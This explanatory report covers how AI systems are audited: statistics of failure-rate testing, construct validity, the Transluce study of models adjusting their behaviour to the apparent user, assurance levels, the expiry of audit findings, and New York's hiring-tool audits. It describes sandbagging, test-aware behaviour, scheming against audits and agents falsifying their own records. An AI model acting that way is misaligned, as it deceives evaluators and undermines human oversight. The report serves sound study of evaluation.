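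Outsiders can find serious faults in a safety case without running any tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, examined the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its situation. Tests suggested that Gemini did not have both, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

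The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. The reviewers' definition of a severe loss starts at $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss is too small to qualify, but CrowdStrike's does, and one good counter-example is enough to put the premise in doubt.

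The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the system included tools and memory. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They still praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit, and they could review its argument only because DeepMind had published it.

A well-presented case can merely rubber-stamp a decision, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that tight deadlines and AI-written documents make it easier to produce a coherent case that nobody understands. They suggest that whoever approves a system should have to explain the argument, challenge it and list the parts they do not understand. They have designed tests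 of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### How many tests are enough

The 2,995 requests in the table come from a standard formula. Suppose the chatbot fails on a share p of requests. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants n to be large enough that a chatbot with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

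(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An auditor needs at least 2,995 tests without a failure to say with 95% confidence that an AI system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For low failure rates like this, dividing 3 by the rate gives a good estimate of the number of tests needed. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) explains how programmers use similar arithmetic to decide how many clean runs they need before they believe they have fixed an intermittent bug.

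One failure changes the sum a good deal. The auditor now has to make it unlikely that a chatbot with a failure rate of p would fail either once or not at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If one test fails, an auditor needs 4,742 tests in total to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one failure in 2,995 tests, the auditor could claim only that the rate was below about 1.6 in 1,000.

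Extending a test after a failure gives a bad chatbot a second chance to pass. If an auditor runs 2,995 tests, continues to 4,742 if one fails, and passes the chatbot if there are no more failures, a chatbot that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 requests would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. This is a practical reason to register the plan beforehand.

The zero-failure test can also reject good products. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. For this chatbot, about 19,400 tests with up to 12 failures allowed would keep the first risk at 5% and cut the second to about 20%.

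With small samples, the correct conclusion is often that it is not yet clear whether a system meets the requirement. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 tests when the required pass rate is 85%. The agent scored 90%, but its true pass rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%, so the method returns "inconclusive".

For very rare disasters, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting that target with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 250 million kilometres, according to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving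 car has fatal accidents less often, a company would have to drive it about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

### Unrepresentative tests and determined attackers

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that they are a random sample of real use. AI tests often break both assumptions.

Suppose the auditor writes 100 requests and rewords each about 30 times to reach 2,995 tests. If the chatbot treats all versions of a request alike, the auditor has only 100 independent tests, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to calculate how much confidence is justified when the tests may not be independent, but this calculation doesn't make up for the lack of varied requests.

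Now suppose all the tests are in English, while 2% of real requests are in languages the company has neglected, and the chatbot fails on one in ten of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, and more English tests would never reveal it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) makes the same point about software that recognises stop signs. In its example, the software can miss up to 148 of 100,000 test images and still meet its target, but only if the images are representative of the German streets where cars will use it.

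The wording of a test question can have a large effect on the result. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would admit to being AI when a user asked. The text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who wrote all the questions in one style could easily misjudge a model.

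Attackers learn from each refusal, and may find a wording that works almost every time and post it online. Even someone who sent 1,000 requests at random to a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The auditor therefore has to report attacks differently from ordinary use, by saying who tried, for how long and with what methods. It is useful to know that five specialists could not break the system in three weeks, but the auditor cannot calculate a failure rate from that result.

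It is just as wrong to conclude that failures are common because specialists searched for them and found many. Ordinary users may still hardly ever see one. Anthropic warns of this in its own research, where researchers deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models under test. It also cautions against ranking models by the resulting failure rates, since the researchers may not have found the set-up that would make a better-scoring model fail.

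### Whether a test measures what it should

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. For example, a chemistry exam might measure how much chemistry a model knows but not whether the model could guide a beginner through a difficult synthesis.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of what they were measuring or gave no definition, and slightly less than half offered no justification or evidence of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covered mainly benchmarks from leading academic conferences, so the private tests that auditors write could be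 better or worse.

Public benchmarks also fail to test some of the most important capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union's list of model capabilities. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% with reliable performance. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Specialist groups such as METR do test for some of these, but an auditor who relied on public benchmarks would have no evidence about them.

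Tests also lose value when they leak into training data. A model that was trained on the answers to an ability test will look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution if the ability is dangerous. A leaked refusal test is worse, because the company may have trained the chatbot to refuse those exact requests but not similar ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on auditors' questions. They also suggest planting canaries, distinctive pieces of text that help auditors detect whether a model was trained on the test.

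### Models that respond to who is asking

A model that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models could sandbag. They suggested training the model on examples of success to bring out hidden abilities, but warned that this could fail if the examples were poor.

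In August 2026 Transluce published evidence of a related but milder effect. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who the user appears to be. They put together 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gave the model each user's name, occupation and email address as background information.

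The tasks were the same for every user, with about 100 items in each set. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems and answered borderline harmful requests. The older Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers out of ten.

The average effects were small but statistically clear. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with the general public. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also wrote out reasoning more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests.

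Some individuals had much larger effects. The model questioned the motives behind borderline requests 7.3 points less often with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more often with the linguist Emily Bender. With Askell, the model's confidence in its predictions also fell by 5 points. Outright refusals hardly changed on average. The researchers stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves.

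The researchers then compared how 24 models from six families responded to a user identified as Askell and to ordinary users. Stated confidence was lower for Askell on 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 16. The models' written reasoning did little to reveal this. In the main experiment, it mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%, although the researchers could read only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned the user in 30% of cases. The figure was below 3% for the newest Claude and GPT models but still 63% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

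This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. The team scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot. Other tasks showed none, including one in which the model judged whether another AI had cheated. Most of the measures concern what a model says about itself or how it phrases a reply, and the effects may not carry over to serious work. When the team repeated the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the average effects were similar but individuals ranked differently. Askell ranked only 45th, and an invented employee of the AI safety group Redwood Research came second.

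That invented employee should worry auditors, who often work for this kind of organisation. An auditor could send the same requests from an ordinary account and from one with a METR address, and report any difference. Precise criteria may also help, since three of the four detailed marking guides tested removed the gap in grades.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objected that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples of real use and tests, because a model is unlikely to respond to real use as if it were a test, but only tests can show how it would behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

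### What an auditor can establish

Tests are best at proving that a model can do something. If a chatbot gives one correct and usable recipe for a nerve agent, it has the knowledge, however many times it refuses. Tests can also support a claim about how often a particular version fails in a well-defined kind of use, provided the maximum acceptable failure rate is not too low and the test cases are representative of that use.

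Proving that a model can't do something is much harder than proving that it can. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three arguments a company might make: that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop the model from using it, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. To support the first argument, the auditor needs to try hard to elicit the ability and leave a margin in case better elicitation methods are found. Training records also help because they can show whether the model was trained on the test questions.

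The argument from safeguards depends on the company as well as the model. The auditor can attack the filters, but also needs to know who can switch them off, whether anyone reads the alerts and how quickly staff respond. Feakins and colleagues compare this to aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

Nobody can yet establish the third argument for a model that may recognise tests. An auditor would expect good test behaviour both from a trustworthy model and from one that behaves well only when it detects a test, so the result does little to tell them apart. Training records and better methods for reading the model's internals might eventually help. Testing also cannot show that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, or that no future technique will draw out a hidden ability. If a company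 asks an auditor to confirm such a claim, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on it and report the narrower findings that the evidence supports.

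## Levels of assurance and how long a finding stays valid

Two auditors might examine the same developer and both report finding no serious security problem. If one spent three weeks reading documents the company chose and the other spent six months testing its systems, the longer audit deserves more confidence because it was more likely to find any problem that existed.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose one developer in five has a serious security hole, a short audit finds 30% of such holes, a long audit finds 80%, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean short audit, the chance that the developer has a hole is

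(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

After a clean long audit, the same calculation with 0.2 in place of 0.7 gives about a 5% chance of a hole. If the company would have hidden any hole too well for the short audit to find, a clean result from that audit leaves the chance at 20%.

Auditors rarely know their own detection rates, so Brundage and colleagues describe their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in words. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust.

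### The four levels

An AAL rates the audit, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Scope and time | Access | Taken on trust | Deception that could go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Almost any deliberate concealment |
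| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | A partial view of the models' internals, samples of logs, safety and security documents, incident records, staff in several teams | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | All models and training data, any process or decision, relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
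| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, spends a limited time attacking the system and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a result would rule out an obvious danger, but not an ability that takes skill to draw out.

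Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice, and gave METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained additional private evidence in writing and in conversation, but it still had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work of this depth would not count as an audit in some other fields.

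An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that the model being sold is the one being audited. Comparing release checklists and decision records with what staff say can reveal carelessness or show that the company reported only its best results. According to the paper, AAL-2 was likely to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

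At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. AAL-4 is meant for readers who would not be satisfied with this because they believe the company would cheat whenever it could. One example is a government that has agreed safety standards with a rival state. Several unconnected teams would check the company separately, take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

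### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still lack

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve when they wrote, and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were unsure of both dates.

The biggest gap is in knowing whether the company has shown the auditor everything. One remedy is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips do. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running for a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. If its logs account for 97% of that time, about 2.2 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough to run 3,000 chips on a secret model all month. The auditor could rule out only a secret run larger than that. Even this requires unfalsified logs and a correct chip count, so researchers are working on "proof of training", technical evidence that a developer used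 its computing power as it says.

Auditors also need ways to verify claims about confidential information without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its private data or system without revealing anything else. For example, a company might show that a model has a certain privacy property without disclosing the weights. These proofs are still too demanding to use at scale. In a related method, secure hardware hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

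Auditors working at the higher levels have to guard against deception by models as well as by people. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. By August, METR had found in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that agents had falsified some of their own records, though on a small scale. An AAL-3 auditor who uses AI agents to monitor a developer would need to check those agents too.

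### Auditing a claim about stolen weights

The claim "our model weights are protected from theft" is too broad to audit, because stopping a criminal gang is much easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service or an employee. Suppose the chatbot company narrows it to "an outside criminal group could not copy the weights of the model on sale." Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had intellectual property related to their AI research stolen.

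An AAL-1 auditor spends four weeks on the chatbot. Testing the chatbot would not show how well the company guards its servers, so the auditor reads the security policy and interviews the head of security, who says that only 30 people can access the weights and that each needs a colleague's approval. If the policy and the interview agree, a reader may conclude that the company has a sensible plan with no glaring gaps, but not that the company follows it.

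An AAL-2 auditor spends five months on the claim and brings in penetration testers. The company lists 12 places where it stores copies of the weights, and the team picks four at random. It tries to break into each one and checks the access logs against the company's stated figure of 30 people. Suppose the logs show 41 people, the company revokes access for the extra 11, and no break-in succeeds. A reader may conclude that the controls in those four places withstood a serious attempt, and that practice there now matches the policy.

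Both auditors could truthfully report that they found no unresolved weakness. The AAL-2 finding is much stronger, but if one of the 12 places is badly protected, a random sample of four will miss it two times in three. Sampling also cannot detect a thirteenth copy that the company left off the list, whether by mistake or on purpose.

### Where METR's work at Anthropic falls

No official body awards AALs. In this author's judgement, METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic went well beyond AAL-1 but was not a full AAL-2 audit.

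The evidence was close to what AAL-2 requires, since METR had eleven weeks of access to staff, internal data and the private risk report. METR also independently estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have had to accept the company's figure.

METR's work was much narrower in scope than AAL-2, because it measured the pace of research and AAL-2 also covers a company's wider safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, which would have covered how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Brundage and colleagues include records of how computing power is divided in AAL-2 access, and want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses to share them without an adequate reason.

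AAL-2 also has stricter rules on independence. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which seems reasonable in a field with so few experts. SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, and anyone who agrees would place the assessment at a lower assurance level.

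METR based its conclusion on evidence near the AAL-2 level, but because of Anthropic's redactions, its public report includes little more support for that conclusion than an AAL-1 report might.

METR's newer arrangement, which places six people at Anthropic indefinitely, lasts long enough for AAL-3, and Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company. But an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, process or decision, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A strong audit also takes more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

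### When a finding expires

Even a deep audit's findings can soon be out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models that the company had on 15 July, but METR published the review 113 days later, in November. Readers would have needed newer evidence about the models Anthropic had by then.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for it to hold. The chatbot's conditions might be that the company keeps the same model version and filters and connects no new tools. If the company adds web search, the chatbot may still be safe, but the audit no longer supports that claim.

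Some published reviews already state simple limits on what their findings cover. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so a more capable model needs a new assessment. METR's report on four developers gives the dates of its assessment window. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report argued that its conclusions also applied to future models within a stated scope, so that they would stay valid for longer. That could save work, but someone has to notice when a new model falls outside the scope.

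How often auditors should check something depends on how quickly it changes. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, auditors would re-examine the developer's controls without waiting for the next scheduled review.

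Settings and behaviour can change within hours, so they need automated monitoring. An auditor could record how the approved chatbot answers a private set of questions, then have software ask them again every day and raise an alert if the answers shift. Such tests may detect that a company has changed the model's weights, but researchers do not yet know how reliable the tests are. Little research has examined whether similar tests could detect changes to a chatbot's filters or standing instructions.

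In what the paper calls live certification, an important change automatically flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, an approved aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products far more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as important. If every small update triggers a review, auditors will never finish, but a loose rule could let a company weaken a filter in ten small steps without any review. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker, updated when something important changes, that shows each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

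### A yearly audit of a product that changes weekly

Suppose the chatbot company updates its product every week, and each update has a 2% chance of making the audit's main finding false. The chance that the finding is still true after n weeks is 0.98ⁿ, which is 78% after 12 weeks, 59% after half a year and 35% after a full year. A customer who reads the report just before the next annual audit would be relying on a finding that is probably false.

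Now suppose that automated monitoring catches nine in ten of the harmful updates and suspends the certificate each time. The company would then have a 61% chance of losing its certificate at some point in the year. But if the certificate were still in force after 52 weeks, the finding would have a 90% chance of being true:

0.98⁵² / 0.982⁵² ≈ 0.90

With monitoring, customers usually learn when the finding has stopped being true, but the finding does not last longer. The calculation assumes that the weekly risks are independent and that the monitoring works equally well all year, which may be optimistic if the company learns what the monitor checks for.

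### Marketing, cost and access

A company could advertise itself as "AAL-2 audited" without mentioning that the auditor examined only one product or found weak safeguards. The label "embedded" already covers very different depths of access at Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors might also learn to do the minimum that earns a level. Brundage and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's Law, in which people pursue a target and neglect its purpose.

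They reply that every audit report should state its scope, exclusions and limitations alongside its level of assurance. They would keep the goals of auditing fixed while letting the methods change with the technology, and have an independent body inspect the auditors. They also want outside watchdogs to check which level each published audit fits. Auditors could start stating these limits now, but most of the other safeguards depend on institutions that do not exist yet, so for now a level is only the auditor's own description of the work.

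An assurance level shows how deeply an auditor looked, but not whether the auditor interpreted the evidence well. Cotra argues for publishing enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. Auditors can publish both the level and the evidence, but the deepest audits will depend most on material that companies want to keep secret.

The higher levels may also cost too much, at several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level should match the harm a mistaken audit could do. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, perhaps those whose systems are no more than three months behind the best. Automation could lower the price, although they accept that auditors may need to spend the savings on more testing.

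The objection about access is harder to answer, because checking at AAL-3 that nobody can steal a model's weights requires a company to let more people near them, which creates new ways to steal them. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting the auditors thoroughly and dividing the secrets among them, so that no single person could leak everything. They also propose data diodes, devices that send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but let no commands back in. Vetting and dividing secrets are possible now and should be enough for early trials of AAL-3, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that such labour-intensive methods could cover the whole industry. AAL-4 would need tools that nobody has yet shown to work on a frontier model, so a developer would have good reason to refuse it for now.

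## Audits of hiring tools and other commercial AI products

Employers in New York City have had to publish audits of certain hiring software since July 2023, so hiring tools have a longer public record of audits than frontier developers do. Most of that record is discouraging. Many companies also voluntarily buy certificates for their AI products. The European Union will soon require checks on many high-risk systems, though developers will often do the checks themselves.

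### New York's law and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The rule excludes auditors who helped make, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a material financial interest in either, according to its text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, so the auditee-pays problem remains.

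The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, tells auditors to calculate it for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software selects 200 of the men and 136 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool.

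If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss serious bias among the top candidates. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.43.

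### Employers decided whether the law applied to them

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students did this in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

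The study can't show how many employers broke the law. The students found no audit for about 95% of them, but some may not have used such software, some may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their software. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

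The city's definition made it easy for employers to decide they were exempt. The law applies only if the employer does one of three things with the software's output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single factor
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

Suppose two employers buy the same software. One weights the software's score at 50%, an interview at 30% and a written test at 20%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other factor. The other weights the score and the interview equally, at 40% each, so it may not need an audit, although its software could be just as biased. An outsider would have to know the weights to tell the two employers apart, and would also have to trust that hiring managers follow them.

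Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law may have protected that company's applicants from a biased tool, or it may just as easily have removed a tool that was fairer than the managers who replaced it.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer with a 2% chance of paying that maximum has an expected cost of about $11,000. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 made a $2 million discrimination claim one percentage point more likely, the expected cost of publishing would be $20,000. These probabilities and the size of the claim are invented, but lawyers could reasonably advise a client with bad results not to publish.

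There is some evidence that employers withheld unfavorable audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low. One employer had removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the students working on Wright's study began their search, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

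### What the published audits left out

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), looked at the quality of the audits that employers did publish. The team spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

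At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This share is much higher than nine ratios in 386 partly because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. The later study also had a much larger sample. All the low ratios came from comparisons between racial groups, or between combinations of race and sex such as Black women and white men, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

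Many of the higher ratios are also unreliable because candidates often do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants had not given their sex. If all 100 were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 136 / 500, or 27.2%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 236 / 500, or 47.2%. With the men's rate still at 40%, the reported ratio would be 0.85, but the true ratio could be anything from 0.68 to 1.18.

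Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest possible value of each impact ratio in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and 70% of these values were below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. An audit that reports a ratio just above 0.8 while missing many applicants is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats people equally.

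Some audits contained little evidence about real hiring. The rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Real records might also come from other companies, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data. Readers often could not tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the employer that published the audit.

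One auditor wrote in its reports that tools had "passed", including tools with no demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor must have used its own. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

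The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the Comptroller's staff tried to make some through the city's public telephone line. Most of the test calls never reached the responsible department, and in one case the city told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city said it had no evidence of widespread violations, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if callers can't reach the department.

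The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found very few problems. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. The department had taken the 32 names from published research on companies that had already posted audits, so it could find faulty audits but not employers that had failed to publish a required one.

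The Comptroller found that the city had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had thought the city lacked this power.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, help from the city's technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to research why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. The promised changes should make it harder to publish a poor audit, but they will do little about employers that have quietly decided they are exempt.

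A small change to the law could help more. Every employer that uses hiring software would have to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one, and the city could check a sample of the explanations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits, which would also stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done.

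### Certificates for managing AI

Companies that want to reassure customers about their AI can pay to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks whether the company has AI policies and people responsible for them, assesses risks and possible harms, keeps records, and reviews its own performance. ANAB, an American accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for this work in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that was itself accredited in May 2025.

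A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. This should prevent a firm with no knowledge of AI from certifying a company after a brief review of its paperwork.

Even a well-qualified certifier may have no grounds to object to a biased product. For example, a vendor's policy might require a bias test before each release and a senior manager's decision on the result. If the test gives an impact ratio of 0.6, the manager could record the reasons for accepting the risk and approve the release. The certifier may ask whether that decision followed the company's policy, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum impact ratio. A company with lower standards could therefore find it easier to follow its policy than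 a company with higher ones.

The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps proper records of tests and incidents is easier to audit later. Brown argues that management certificates and technical assurance of particular systems should complement each other.

### Controls examinations with repeated tests

In 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which checks the company, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes new tests of the company's product every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells this kind of work.

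In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. For a customer service agent, the accountant might check who can change its instructions. AIUC-1 testers would instead try to trick the agent into revealing another customer's records. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while a firm such as Schellman collects the audit evidence. According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of such attacks, based on real incidents, and covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

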